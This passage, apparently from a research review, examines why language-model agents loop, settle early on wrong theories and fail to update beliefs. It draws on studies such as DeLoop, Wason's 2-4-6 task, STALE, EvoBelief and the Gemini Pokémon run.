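Summarization adds loops mostly because the agent loses the record of its earlier calls. Under summarization, 32.1% of runs repeated only calls that the harness had already summarized. The other looping runs, 25.2% of all runs, repeated a call still in the context. That is close to the 29.0% that looped when the agent had its full history.

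Small risks add up over a run, which can explain why a model that repeats a recorded action only 3.3% of the time still loops in more than a quarter of runs. If an agent had a 3.3% chance of repeating itself at each of 11 steps, it would do so at least once in about 31% of runs. The comparison is rough because the 3.3% covers only repeats of the latest action, not older ones.

### Programs with no stopping point

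The program around the model can also keep an agent going indefinitely. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) presents IAL-Scan, a tool that searches an agent's source code for cycles with no effective limit. A cycle counts only if it repeatedly calls a model or tool, or keeps adding to the agent's history. Such a cycle is safe if a turn limit, timeout or spending cap covers all of it.

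One virtual assistant published by NVIDIA checks whether the model has returned usable text or a tool call. If not, it adds a message asking for a real output and calls the model again. Nothing limits the number of attempts, and each one makes the history longer. Another project asks a model for a plan, discards any reply it cannot parse, and asks again until one works.

IAL-Scan flagged 74 cases in 6,549 projects. Two reviewers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects (0.7% of those scanned). The most common were retries without a limit (17 cases), repeated tool calls without a limit (16) and conversations between agents with no maximum number of turns (14). The reviewers confirmed these faults by reading code, so the count does not measure how often the programs actually run forever. It also leaves out agents that make no progress for reasons that aren't visible in the code.

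A missing limit lets a run continue when the model keeps choosing the same action, but it doesn't cause the repetition. A run can also go on indefinitely without being repetitive. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) told two agents to answer each other's messages with a comment and a further question. The exchange lasted at least nine days, during which the agents designed a protocol for working together.

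### Blocking, reminding and retraining

An obvious remedy is a blocker, which stops the agent from repeating a call and returns the old result with a warning. Chen and colleagues compared it with several alternatives. An action ledger adds a list of past actions to the summary. With reflection, the model criticizes its own behavior when a detector finds that it is stuck. The team also trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task, and subtracted reward for each looping action.

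DeLoop trains the model on its own loops. Whenever the agent loops and later does something else, the method builds a pair of actions. The rejected action, y⁻, is the looping one. The preferred action, y⁺, is the first later action in the same run that is a different call and not itself a loop. On the server grid, y⁻ is the repeated search and y⁺ is the call that marks the server as visited. The history just before the loop is x. Training then reduces this quantity, which comes from a standard method called direct preference optimization:

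L = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

π is the probability that the model in training gives to an action, and π₀ is the probability that the original model gave it. σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.05, controls how much a change in probability counts. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and L is about 0.69. L falls as the preferred action gains probability relative to the rejected one.

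The preferred action can lose probability during training, as long as the rejected one loses more. In one training run, the average log-probability of the preferred actions fell by 7.1 and that of the looping actions by 92.0, so the training worked almost entirely by making the looping actions less likely. The expression inside σ was then 0.05 × (92.0 − 7.1) ≈ 4.2, and L was close to 0.01.

None of this requires knowing whether the agent solved its task, and 82.6% of the 8,000 pairs came from failed runs. But both actions in each pair matter, because the loop rate was still 37.7% when Chen and colleagues trained the model only to imitate the preferred ones.

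The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on 300 CodeGym tasks. Every row except the last uses summaries, and the loop column counts only calls that the harness ran.

| Method | Runs with a loop | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| Action ledger | 62.7% | 23.3% | 15.5 |
| Reflection when stuck | 55.3% | 24.3% | 14.6 |
| Duplicate blocker | 5.7% | 25.3% | 14.7 |
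| GRPO with a loop penalty | 15.0% | 24.7% | 6.4 |
| DeLoop | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.7 |
| DeLoop and blocker | 1.3% | 27.7% | 4.8 |
| Full history, no fix | 29.0% | 31.7% | 12.2 |

Reflection and the ledger made little difference. The ledger's slightly worse result comes from a single set of 300 runs, so it could be chance, but it fits the finding that agents often repeat calls they can still see.

The blocker looks as effective as DeLoop when only executed calls are counted, but it didn't reduce how often the agent tried to repeat a call. With the blocker, Qwen3-8B proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without it. Each refused call still used a turn and the tokens needed to write it. A blocker that compares only calls also can't distinguish a useless repeat from a sensible check on something that has changed. Without any fix, 10.6% of Qwen3-8B's steps were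 repeats that returned something new.

DeLoop reduced looping actions, the useless kind of repeat, from 24.9% of steps to 2.5%. Informative repeats fell less, from 10.6% to 5.8%. Among the sixth to tenth steps of a run, the share of looping actions fell from 22.3% to 4.1%, so shorter runs, which have fewer chances to loop, do not explain the whole drop.

DeLoop mainly taught the model to end the task when it was looping, rather than to recover. Chen and colleagues took 250 points where the agent had looped and recorded what each version of the model did next. The trained version ended the task and submitted an answer 24.0% of the time, up from 3.6%. It chose the looping action 6.0% of the time, down from 15.6%. It chose the action that had originally broken the loop in roughly a fifth of cases, about as often as before.

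### Whether loops cause failure

Runs with loops fail more often, but a hard task could cause both the loop and the failure. The CodeGym results give some reason to suspect this. With the full history, the odds of failure were 1.62 times as high for tasks in which Qwen3-8B looped and 2.00 times as high for tasks in which it repeated a call and received a new observation. If wasted steps were the main problem, looping should have had the stronger association with failure, because its repeated calls returned nothing new.

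Removing the loops is a better test, and it barely changed the success rate of Qwen3-8B. DeLoop cut the loop rate from 57.3% to 6.1%, while success rose from 25.1% to 25.9%. On 164 of the 300 tasks, the trained model answered within four steps on average. It succeeded in 30.1% of its runs on those tasks, taking an average of 2.7 steps. The untrained model succeeded equally often but took 13.0 steps, so its extra ten or so steps, loops included, did not help it solve more.

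Success can also rise while the loops remain. Chen and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen3-8B only on pairs from other environments, such as household text games and command-line tasks. It still looped in 55.3% of CodeGym runs but solved 31.3% of the tasks. DeLoop-Mix, which combined those pairs with the CodeGym ones, looped in 10.1% of runs and solved 30.3%, so its higher success probably came from the additional training data and had little to do with the reduction in loops.

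The results on larger models are the best evidence that loops do some harm. On Qwen3-32B, DeLoop reduced the loop rate from 38.5% to 12.9% and raised success from 37.7% to 44.8%. That recovered most of the nine percentage points the model had lost when the harness began summarizing its history. On Qwen3-14B, the loop rate fell from 42.9% to 12.3% and success rose from 45.1% to 52.3%. A more capable model may make better use of the steps it saves, while a weaker one that stops looping may still fail, but sooner.

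But another result for Qwen3-14B complicates this explanation. Those gains came from training on loops in the model's own runs. When Chen and colleagues instead trained it on the 8,000 pairs from Qwen3-8B, its loop rate fell further, to 9.3%, but it solved only 44.3% of tasks, slightly fewer than with no training. If loops had been what limited the model's performance, this version should have improved at least as much. The model may have learned something useful from the pairs from its own runs besides avoiding repeats.

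Results from other environments also show that reducing loops does not always raise success. On AppWorld's everyday digital tasks, DeLoop-Mix lowered Qwen3-8B's loop rate from 73.7% to 40.9%, but its success rate fell from 7.0% to 5.8%. On 830 web research questions, DeLoop-Mix reduced the share of runs with loops from 22.4% to 1.2%, and accuracy stayed the same.

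## Settling too early on one strategy or explanation

An agent can avoid loops and still learn very little, because it chooses its own tests. If it guesses a rule early and then tries only cases where the rule should hold, its observations all fit the guess, and it never sees the evidence that would favor another explanation.

### The 2-4-6 task

The psychologist Peter Wason demonstrated this in people in 1960. He told participants that the numbers 2-4-6 fit a hidden rule and asked them to find it by proposing other triples, telling them whether each one fit. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. A natural first guess is "even numbers rising by two", and someone who tested it with 8-10-12, 20-22-24 and 100-102-104 would hear yes every time, because those triples fit both rules.

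Each answer should change the odds between the two rules like this:

odds after = odds before × P(answer | guess) / P(answer | hidden rule)

Both rules predict a yes for 8-10-12 with certainty, so the fraction is 1/1 and the odds don't change. A hundred more triples of the same kind wouldn't change them either.

| Triple | "Even numbers rising by two" predicts | "Increasing order" gives | Effect on the guess |
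|---|---|---|---|
| 8-10-12 | yes | yes | none |
| 6-4-2 | no | no | none |
| 5-6-7 | no | yes | refutes it |

The triple 6-4-2 doesn't fit the guess, but testing it doesn't help to choose between these two rules. Only a triple that fits one rule but not the other can do that.

Six of the 29 participants named the right rule on their first attempt, and 21 eventually found it. Wason also compared how often people tested triples that contradicted their current guess with how often they tested ones that fit it. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen et al., 2026) reports that the ratio of contradicting to fitting triples averaged 1.79 for people whose first answer was right and 0.24 for people whose first answer was wrong.

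### Language models on the same task

Jhaveri and colleagues adapted the task for language models. Each game begins with a triple that fits four rules, one of which is the hidden one. For example, 97-67-37 fits "all prime", "all positive", "non-increasing" and "contains a prime". The model states a guess, tests a triple, learns whether the triple fits the hidden rule, and repeats this 45 times. It never learns whether a guess is right. Each model played 80 games, and the researchers measured bias much as Wason had:

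I:C = (tests that contradict the current guess) / (tests that fit it)

They pooled the tests from all games and ignored any that came after the first correct guess. A ratio of 0.25 means one test in five contradicted the guess.

In the April 2026 results, all eleven models (counting three Qwen3 models twice, with reasoning on and off) had a ratio below 1. Success ranged from 6% of games for Qwen3-8B without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose ratio of 0.66 was among the highest. Models with higher ratios generally found more rules. GPT-4o found the rule in 11% of games, always by guessing it before its first test.

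A higher ratio does not always go with better results, though. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B found 41% of the rules instead of 33%, even as its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The two smaller Qwen3 models also improved as their ratios fell. Reasoning must have helped in some other way, perhaps by letting the models draw better conclusions from the same answers. A model that answers without reasoning may also contradict its own guess by mistake, which raises the ratio without improving its tests.

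### When confirming tests are sound

In 1987, the psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha objected that testing cases that fit a guess is not necessarily a bias. It depends on whether the hidden rule is broader or narrower than the guess. Suppose a model sees 97-67-37 and guesses "all positive", while the hidden rule is "all prime". The triple 8-6-4 fits the guess but gets a no, which refutes the guess. If the guess is instead "all prime" and the hidden rule is "all positive", every triple of primes gets a yes, so only a triple that doesn't fit the guess can expose the mistake.

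The same is true when an agent searches for a key. If it thinks the key is in a certain drawer, it is right to open that drawer, because finding the drawer empty would disprove the guess.

The ratio therefore counts some good tests as signs of bias. Jhaveri and colleagues kept it because most of their hidden rules were broad. The results by type of rule give that choice some support, since models that start from a narrow guess and test only cases that fit it should struggle most with broad rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 92% of the rules about number properties, such as "all prime", but only 40% of those about signs, such as "all positive".

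### Prompts and training that change the tests

Jhaveri and colleagues also tried two remedies psychologists had developed for people. For Think-in-Opposites, they told the model to pick a feature of the previous triple and test a triple with the opposite feature. For Dual-Goal, they told it to find two rules, one for triples called DAX and another for triples called MED, where MED means everything that isn't DAX. The feedback was then "DAX" or "MED" instead of yes or no.

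The paper illustrates the difference with a game that starts from 12, −36, −36, where the hidden rule is "all even". With the ordinary prompt, the model guessed that the last two numbers must be equal. It tested 2-4-4 and 4-6-6, which both fit the rule, and kept its guess. With the Dual-Goal prompt, it made the same guess but tested 2-4-6. This was labeled DAX, meaning it fit the rule, so the last two numbers did not have to be equal. The model's next guess was correct.

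The table shows the share of rules found by the six models that reasoned before answering, with the I:C ratio in parentheses.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 21% (0.15) | 36% (0.35) | 40% (0.55) |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% (0.19) | 48% (0.26) | 58% (0.40) |
| Qwen3-32B | 41% (0.14) | 61% (0.54) | 60% (0.77) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 35% (0.32) | 46% (0.48) | 50% (0.61) |
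| QwQ-32B | 50% (0.36) | 59% (0.37) | 58% (0.81) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% (0.66) | 78% (0.75) | 78% (0.77) |

The paper's main result, a rise from 42% to 56%, matches the average for these six. Without reasoning, Think-in-Opposites raised success by about six percentage points and Dual-Goal lowered it by about as much.

It is less clear that the prompts worked by producing more disconfirming tests. With Think-in-Opposites, the share of rules QwQ-32B found rose by nine percentage points, although its ratio hardly changed. In an easier version of the game, where models got a list of possible rules and only four tests, Think-in-Opposites raised Qwen3-14B's ratio from 0.87 to 1.91, but its success rate stayed at 79%.

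The researchers also trained models to test this way without the special prompt. After training on tests it had proposed under Think-in-Opposites, Qwen3-32B found 64% of the rules with the ordinary prompt, up from 41%. Some of the improvement carried over to the Blicket test, a different puzzle in which the player works out which objects switch on a machine. Success there rose from 57% to 77%. Qwen3-8B, trained the same way on its own tests, improved by only two points there, which could easily be chance.

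*Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents whose actions have lasting effects. Before each such action, the model predicts what it will achieve and lists specific ways the prediction could be wrong. It finishes the list before checking anything on it because, according to earlier research the paper cites, a model that lists and checks possible errors at the same time tends to list only those it expects to settle easily.

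More checking does not always help an agent. In *Guessing Without Momentum* (November 2026), Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati studied a compressed version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. They reported that fine-tuning made the model check its rules far more often, but that it completed fewer levels of unfamiliar games within the same time limits.

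General advice to check also did little. The team took five points where the model had misread or overlooked something and sampled its next reply with different kinds of help. The model took the same step as a more successful run in 18 of 80 replies when given general advice to check, and in 54 of 80 when given a note stating the missed fact.

### Locking in during long runs

In *UltraHorizon*, agents spend dozens or hundreds of steps working out the hidden rules of three simulated environments. Luo and colleagues call it in-context locking when an agent fixes on an early pattern or assumption and then explores only a narrow range of familiar actions. In the simulated genetics laboratory, for example, DeepSeek-V3 kept crossing blue organisms with white ones. The offspring were blue and white, and the agent repeatedly took this as confirmation of incomplete dominance or co-dominance, in which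 neither color fully hides the other.

The hidden rule was complete dominance, with blue masking white. A blue parent that also carries the white gene would produce the same mix of offspring, so the result didn't support the agent's theory over the true one. The agent kept reasoning this way for dozens of steps.

Luo and colleagues support their account with a measurement of entropy, which describes how widely a model spreads its probabilities over possible next words:

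H = −Σ p log₂ p

If two words are equally likely, the entropy H is 1 bit. If one of them has a probability of 99%, H is 0.08 bits. In all three environments, the median entropy of GLM-4.5 fell during a run and rose slightly at the end, when the model wrote its final answer.

The fall in entropy is weak evidence of in-context locking, though the researchers treat it as confirmation. Entropy should also fall when a model gets used to the format of its notes, or when it has correctly worked out the rules. Comparing successful runs with failed ones would be a better test. The researchers also report the measurement only for GLM-4.5.

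Their results on longer runs are more informative. They set limits of 25 to 150 steps for GLM-4.5 and ran it 32 times at each limit. On a grid where letters have hidden effects, its score peaked at 7.3 out of 100 with 125 steps and fell to 6.6 with 150. In the genetics laboratory, it did best with only 25 steps. The best model in the study averaged 14.3 across the environments, compared with 26.5 for the 33 human participants.

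Settling can also happen within a single decision. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) follows the reasoning behind 1,004 choices among moves up, down, left and right. The preferred move changed six times on average before settling, usually around the middle of the reasoning. The share of sentences describing the state of the world fell from 68% before that point to 29% after it.

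### Forty-seven failed runs of Gemini 3 Pro

In *OdysseyArena* (February 2026), Xu, Yan and colleagues read 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro Preview and sorted the causes by hand. They found limited exploration, by which they essentially mean committing too early, in 38 runs, memory limits in 27, repeated invalid actions in 13 and poor planning in 2.

In one of the environments, the agent controls a set of lights and can switch each one only when certain others are on or off. Suppose light 3 can be switched only when light 2 is on and light 1 is off. An agent that turns on light 2 and then succeeds with light 3 may conclude that only light 2 matters. This works until light 1 is on, when switching light 3 fails and the agent gets only a general failure message. Trying light 3 with light 1 on would have revealed the missing condition earlier, but an agent that believes only light 2 matters has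 no reason to run that test.

When Xu and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro the rules, its success rate in the lights environment rose from 44% to 100%, so it could plan well once it had the right explanation. In another environment, where the agent balances power sources against demand and a budget, giving it the rules lowered its success rate from 30% to 17%, so discovering them was clearly not the only obstacle there.

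The categories overlap, so exploration problems alone may not have caused those 38 failures. At least 18 of the 47 runs had both exploration and memory problems, because the two counts add up to 65. The harness may also have contributed. It kept the agent's past actions and their results but discarded its earlier reasoning, so the agent had no direct record of which explanations it had already considered.

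### Wrong theories and too many theories

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (2026) examines 160 replays of the two models, which both scored below 1% on the benchmark. Coding agents compared the models' reasoning with a written solution for each game, and people then checked the findings.

The most common problem was that a model noticed what an action did but failed to form a general rule from it. In a game called cd82, Opus 4.7 discovered by step 4 that one action rotated a container, and by step 6 that another poured paint. It never worked out that, to copy the target pattern, it should rotate the container and then pour.

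Both models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about matching a key to a goal, as the arcade game Breakout. An early guess like this leads the agent to test features that the game doesn't have.

Completing a level could reinforce an agent's wrong theory. In ka59, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character, which was false but good enough for that level. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but the agent decided that it should click each target to fill it, and never recovered.

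The two models failed differently in the same games. In ar25, where objects move as mirror images, Opus 4.7 recognized the mirroring almost at once and cleared the first level. On the second level it discovered that the mirror line could move, but then started inventing rules about punching holes. GPT-5.5 also named the mirroring, but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi, and never acted consistently on the right idea. In ka59, it identified the targets and the second character it could control, but again did not commit to a plan.

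Part of this contrast may come from how ARC Prize collected the reasoning. GPT-5.5 did not reveal its reasoning in the standard test, so the analysis used a separate run designed to make it describe its interpretation of the game more explicitly. That design may well have led GPT-5.5 to produce more interpretations.

Even so, the replays suggest that "too little exploration" covers more than one fault. Opus 4.7 needed to reconsider its theory, and encouraging it to try something new might have helped. GPT-5.5 had already produced many explanations, including the right one, and needed to rule some out. Both models lacked a test that could distinguish between competing explanations. In ar25, for example, moving one object and seeing another move the opposite way would have been evidence for mirroring and against Tetris.

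Telling an agent like GPT-5.5 to commit may not help either. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, ran Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 research questions. Telling the model to commit to a strategy made its runs more consistent in length than an equally long neutral message did, but its answers were no more accurate. Consistency was also a poor guide to whether the model was right. On 21 of the questions, it gave the same answer in most of its runs and was nearly always wrong.

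A single replay is also limited evidence about a model, because whether a run stays stuck on a bad theory is partly a matter of chance. Aioanei and colleagues restored failed games at four decision points and let Qwen3.8-Flash-Next continue ten times from each. It completed the level in 19 of the 40 attempts without help.

Newer models have surpassed most of those described here. Claude Opus 5.5 has succeeded Opus 4.7, the GPT-6 models have succeeded GPT-5.5, and Gemini 4 has succeeded Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.5 are older still. The replays therefore can't show how often today's strongest models settle too early.

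The problem still occurs in at least one recent smaller model. In one of its games of ls20, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next stepped on a white plus that rotates the key, but wrongly treated the plus as an item it had collected. The key now matched the goal, so the model walked to the goal and finished the level. Both the wrong explanation and the true rule predicted that the goal would open, so finishing the level could not show which was right, but stepping on the plus again would have.

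## Beliefs that are not updated

An agent can hold a wrong belief for a long time if no observation tests it. But agents also keep wrong beliefs after reading evidence against them, and the remedy depends on where the belief came from.

In the house with the hidden key, an agent might wrongly assume from the start that the key is in the kitchen. Most of the false theories in the ARC-AGI-3 replays were like this. Alternatively, the agent might see the key in the hall before someone moves it to the study. The belief was true when the agent formed it, and remembering the hall perfectly would only make the agent more confident that the key is still there. Or the agent might overlook the key on the bedroom shelf, write "bedroom empty" in its notes and rely on that note from then on. Rereading the note can't help, because the note itself is wrong.

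### Belief inertia

In *Seeing Isn't Believing* (April 2026), Wang and colleagues studied how agents respond to what they observe after an action. Their main environment was ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text. In their example, an agent sees a knife on the countertop, then reasons that it still needs to find one and starts searching. They report that ignoring observations in this way is a leading cause of failed runs in both prompted and trained agents.

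To measure what a model believed during a run, they added a yes-or-no question to its history, such as "Is the key currently in the box?" They then read the scores, called logits, that the model gave to "yes" and "no" as its next word. Since a model may favor one answer whatever has happened, they also asked the question with no history and subtracted the result:

s = ℓ_yes(h, q) − ℓ_no(h, q)  
b = ℓ_yes(∅, q) − ℓ_no(∅, q)  
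β = s − b  
A = y × β

Here ℓ is a logit, h is the history, q is the question and ∅ is an empty history. y is 1 if the true answer is yes and −1 if it is no, so A is positive when the belief is correct. Suppose the key is in the box, so y is 1. With no history, the model gives "yes" a logit of 2 and "no" a logit of 3, so b is −1. With the history, the logits are 1 and 4, so s is −3. Then β is −2 and A is also −2, so the model's belief that the key is not in the box is wrong.

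β measures how far the history has moved the model toward "yes" or "no", so its sign can differ from the answer the model would give. For example, if b is −5 and s is −1, β is +4 and counts as a belief in "yes", although the model would still answer "no". The researchers checked the method by comparing its answers with the agent's next piece of reasoning in 100 samples. The two agreed in 96% of cases where the reasoning implied "no" and 92% where it implied "yes".

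They then asked the question at three moments around the overlooked observation:

| Moment | What the model has read | Belief score A |
|---|---|---|
| Before the action | The history so far | Near zero |
| After the action, before its result | The history and the action | Clearly negative |
| After the result | The history, the action and the new observation | Slightly higher, but still negative |

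The agent therefore formed the wrong belief before it saw the result of its action. The observation then only partly corrected that belief. Wang and colleagues call this belief inertia.

In a further test, they added a description of the true state to the history at the same points. The belief scores became positive, and the agents completed markedly more of the tasks, so the agents could act sensibly once they knew the true state. But if the description contained more than the overlooked observation, some of the improvement may have come from new information.

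### What the 100 cases can show

For these tests, the researchers chose 100 cases in which an agent trained by imitation or reinforcement learning had ignored a new observation in its reasoning. Belief scores usually match the reasoning, so this selection made it almost certain that the last score would be negative.

The cases show when the wrong belief appeared, but they can't show how often agents ignore what they see. They also don't establish that the wrong expectation caused the agent to ignore the observation. Agents may form equally wrong expectations before observations that they then use correctly, in which case something else must determine which observations they ignore. Measuring the same three moments in runs where the agent did update its belief would help settle this.

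The cases are evidence against the explanation that the observation got lost in a long history. When Wang and colleagues kept only the last two turns, 95% of the cases still showed belief inertia. The failure is more like that of the agents that read about a planted solution and never used it than like forgetting after compaction.

### Estimate, verify, update

Wang and colleagues propose a remedy called Estimate-Verify-Update, or EVU. The agent keeps a short written description of the current state. After each action it writes what it expected to happen, compares that with the observation, and rewrites the description before choosing its next action. An agent that expected an empty countertop but found a knife there would have to write that down.

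The researchers say that EVU works because the agent commits to a prediction before it sees the result. But their formula for the estimate includes the new observation, and their prompts ask for the prediction and the comparison together. The model could therefore adjust its prediction to fit what it has just read.

The table shows success rates without and with EVU on types of task that the trained models had not seen in training. In ReAct, a common prompting method, the agent reasons in writing before every action.

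| Agent | ALFWorld | VirtualHome | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, ReAct | 47.6% → 49.8% | 12.8% → 13.6% | 57.8% → 60.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no written reasoning | 42.3% → 47.6% | 7.2% → 12.8% | 46.0% → 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained by imitation | 50.7% → 56.7% | 20.0% → 34.4% | 13.7% → 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained with GRPO | 70.8% → 79.1% | 24.8% → 36.0% | 52.8% → 70.8% |

For DeepSeek V3.2 with ReAct, the gains from EVU are so small that they could be due to chance. On VirtualHome, another household simulator, the model completed one more task out of 125. The same model gained more when it didn't write out its reasoning, but with EVU it only matched plain ReAct in the two household environments and still did worse than plain ReAct in ScienceWorld, a simulated school laboratory.

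The small trained models gained much more, but perhaps not mainly from checking their expectations, because EVU also replaces a long history with a short description. MEM1, a method that summarizes the history without checking, reached 64.9% on the same ScienceWorld tasks. If MEM1 used the same GRPO-trained model, summarizing alone would account for about two thirds of the 18-point gain.

### When a change is only implied

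In ALFWorld, the observation states the new fact outright, but people often mention a change only indirectly. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, May 2026) tests such cases with 400 scenarios built from conversations between a user and an assistant. In one, the user says they cycle to work every day and much later mentions a broken leg, without referring to cycling. The assistant should then stop assuming that the user can cycle. Each scenario places the evidence among unrelated conversations, for a total of up to 150,000 tokens.

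Each scenario comes with three tests. The first is a direct question about whether the user still cycles to work. The second is a request that assumes the old fact, such as one for a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day", and the model has to reject the premise. The third is a request for a commuting plan that mentions neither the bike nor the injury, so the model has to act on the change unprompted.

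Half the scenarios change the same fact that the user gave earlier, such as the city they live in. In the others, a change in one fact undermines a different one, as the injury does with the cycling. The table averages the two:

| System | Recognizes the change | Rejects the false premise | Acts on the change | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
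| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized most of the changes when asked about them directly, but usually accepted the old fact when a question assumed it. It also had more trouble with indirect changes, with a recognition rate of 92% when the fact itself had changed and 69% when a change to one fact affected another.

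Retrieving the newer information did not ensure a correct answer. Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, the best of the five existing memory programs they tested, which ran on GPT-4o-mini. When the question asked directly about the old fact, LightMem retrieved the new evidence in 77.5% of cases, but the model still answered wrongly in 56.1% of those. When the question assumed the old fact, it failed in 99.0% of the cases where it had the new evidence. The problem began when LightMem stored the new message. It often recalled the old memory then, but identified only 3.3% of those recalled as needing an update, so both versions stayed in storage with nothing to show which was current.

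CUPMEM, the researchers' prototype, makes that decision when the new message arrives. It searches for older memories that the message might affect, including those about other parts of the user's life, and marks each as current, outdated, replaced or unresolved. This raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from recognizing changes and rejecting false premises. GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM was still much worse at acting on a change than Gemini 3.1 Pro without a memory program.

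Some of the failures may be reasonable caution. In one of the paper's examples, a user who has settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in their boot, where it has come to escape the dry heat outside. The model is supposed to conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland, but a person might first wonder whether the user was on a trip.

### Testing stored beliefs against predictions

CUPMEM relies on a model's judgment to decide when a belief has expired. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, published in October 2026, instead let the environment decide. Their system stores each belief as a rule that can fail:

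C and A ⇒ Y

Each rule has the form "if condition C holds and the agent takes action A, then Y should happen." Before each action, the system predicts the result. If the prediction is wrong, the system proposes rules that could explain why. A new rule can prompt an experiment but can't guide ordinary actions. To do that in the household and grid environments, it needs support from at least two episodes with different objects, and at least one of those results must not depend on a decision the rule influenced. If counterexamples appear later, the system narrows, suspends or retires the rule. A program applies the rules, and the language model stays unchanged.

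In one ALFWorld run, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to cool a mug. From earlier tasks with bread and lettuce, the system had learned that cooling works only when the agent holds the object and stands at the open fridge. It therefore moved the agent to the fridge first and finished in ten decisions. A comparison agent that made predictions but learned no rules tried to cool the mug from across the kitchen. It read "Nothing happens" and did not recover within its limit of 50 decisions.

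On 134 ALFWorld tasks, the rules raised the success rate from 42.5% to 66.4% for Haiku 4.5 and from 44.8% to 76.1% for GPT-5.4. When both agents could also consult records of earlier tasks, the gains fell to about 11 and 22 percentage points, so the records supplied some of the same information as the rules.

The grid game MiniGrid was a more direct test of beliefs that stop being true. The agent had to unlock a door and lift a box in the next room. Only the blue key worked for the first 20 episodes, and then, without warning, only the green key did. In one version, the door also had to be shut and the agent's hands empty before it could lift the box. In that version, Haiku 4.5 with EvoBelief succeeded in 61.7% of episodes before the switch and 95.0% after it, failing in only 3 of the 60 later episodes. The early failures came mostly while it was still discovering the rules, and most of those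 rules still held after the switch.

The comparison agent scored zero in both halves, but it could not learn at all, so its score is only weak evidence that retiring old rules helps. WorldEvolver, a rival system that does learn from failed predictions, also scored zero on this version. On an easier version, WorldEvolver succeeded in 20.0% of episodes before the switch and 26.7% after it, compared with 83.3% and 78.3% for *EvoBelief*.

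The method suits environments where the same action reliably has the same effect, unlike a noisy bandit. The researchers acknowledge that random effects would require statistical tests. They also had to build an interface for each environment to turn its output into records the rules can use.

### False notes in the Gemini Pokémon run

EvoBelief accepts only the environment's output as evidence, never the agent's summary of it. Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a well-known run from that year that shows the danger of trusting summaries. Gemini 2.5 Pro played the video game Pokémon Blue in a harness built by the developer Joel Zhang. Every 100 turns, the harness replaced the record of recent actions with a summary, and every 1,000 turns it compressed the summaries again. The model also kept a list of goals.

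In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, the guard wants an item called Tea, which doesn't exist in Pokémon Blue. Gemini 2.5 Pro came to believe several times that it needed the Tea, and spent many hours looking for it or trying to hand it over.

That belief was wrong from the start and probably came from training text about the remakes. The report uses the term "context poisoning" for false statements about the game that spread through the goals and summaries, and says that they could take a very long time to undo. A false statement could remain in a summary after the harness had discarded the observations that would have refuted it. In another episode, the model planned to walk in and out of a house in the hope that a guard would move.

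As a safeguard, the harness had a second copy of Gemini review the run every 25 turns and look for mistakes. But this copy read the same context, including the false notes, and *Gemini 2.5* identifies the copy as one source of the fixations.

For the second run, the prompt told the model to play as a newcomer and ignore what it knew about the game. The model avoided several of its earlier false beliefs, though the report suggests that it also lost some useful knowledge. PC Gamer's *Google AI happens to be really bad at playing Pokemon* says the first run took 813 hours and the second took 406.5. We can't attribute all of the improvement to the prompt, because Zhang made other changes between the runs.

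*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the same risk in agents that keep notes across tasks. An old summary can override fresh evidence just because the search for relevant notes ranks it higher. The 435 works surveyed in the paper contain more research on storing and retrieving information than on correcting or removing it.

### What later models have done

Newer models have finished these games with less help, but some still wrote false notes. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon*, a 2026 blog post by Julian Bradshaw and a friend, follows several Claude models through Pokémon Red. Claude Opus 4.5 was convinced that items on the ground were worthless, so it spent about 50,000 steps in a building where the key card it needed was on the floor. In a later building, which took 112,000 steps, it kept recording wrong conclusions about which switches opened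 which barriers.

According to a reader's comment under the post, Claude Opus 4.6 had the opposite problem. It wrote an accurate note of what a puzzle switch looked like, then deleted the note while tidying its memory.

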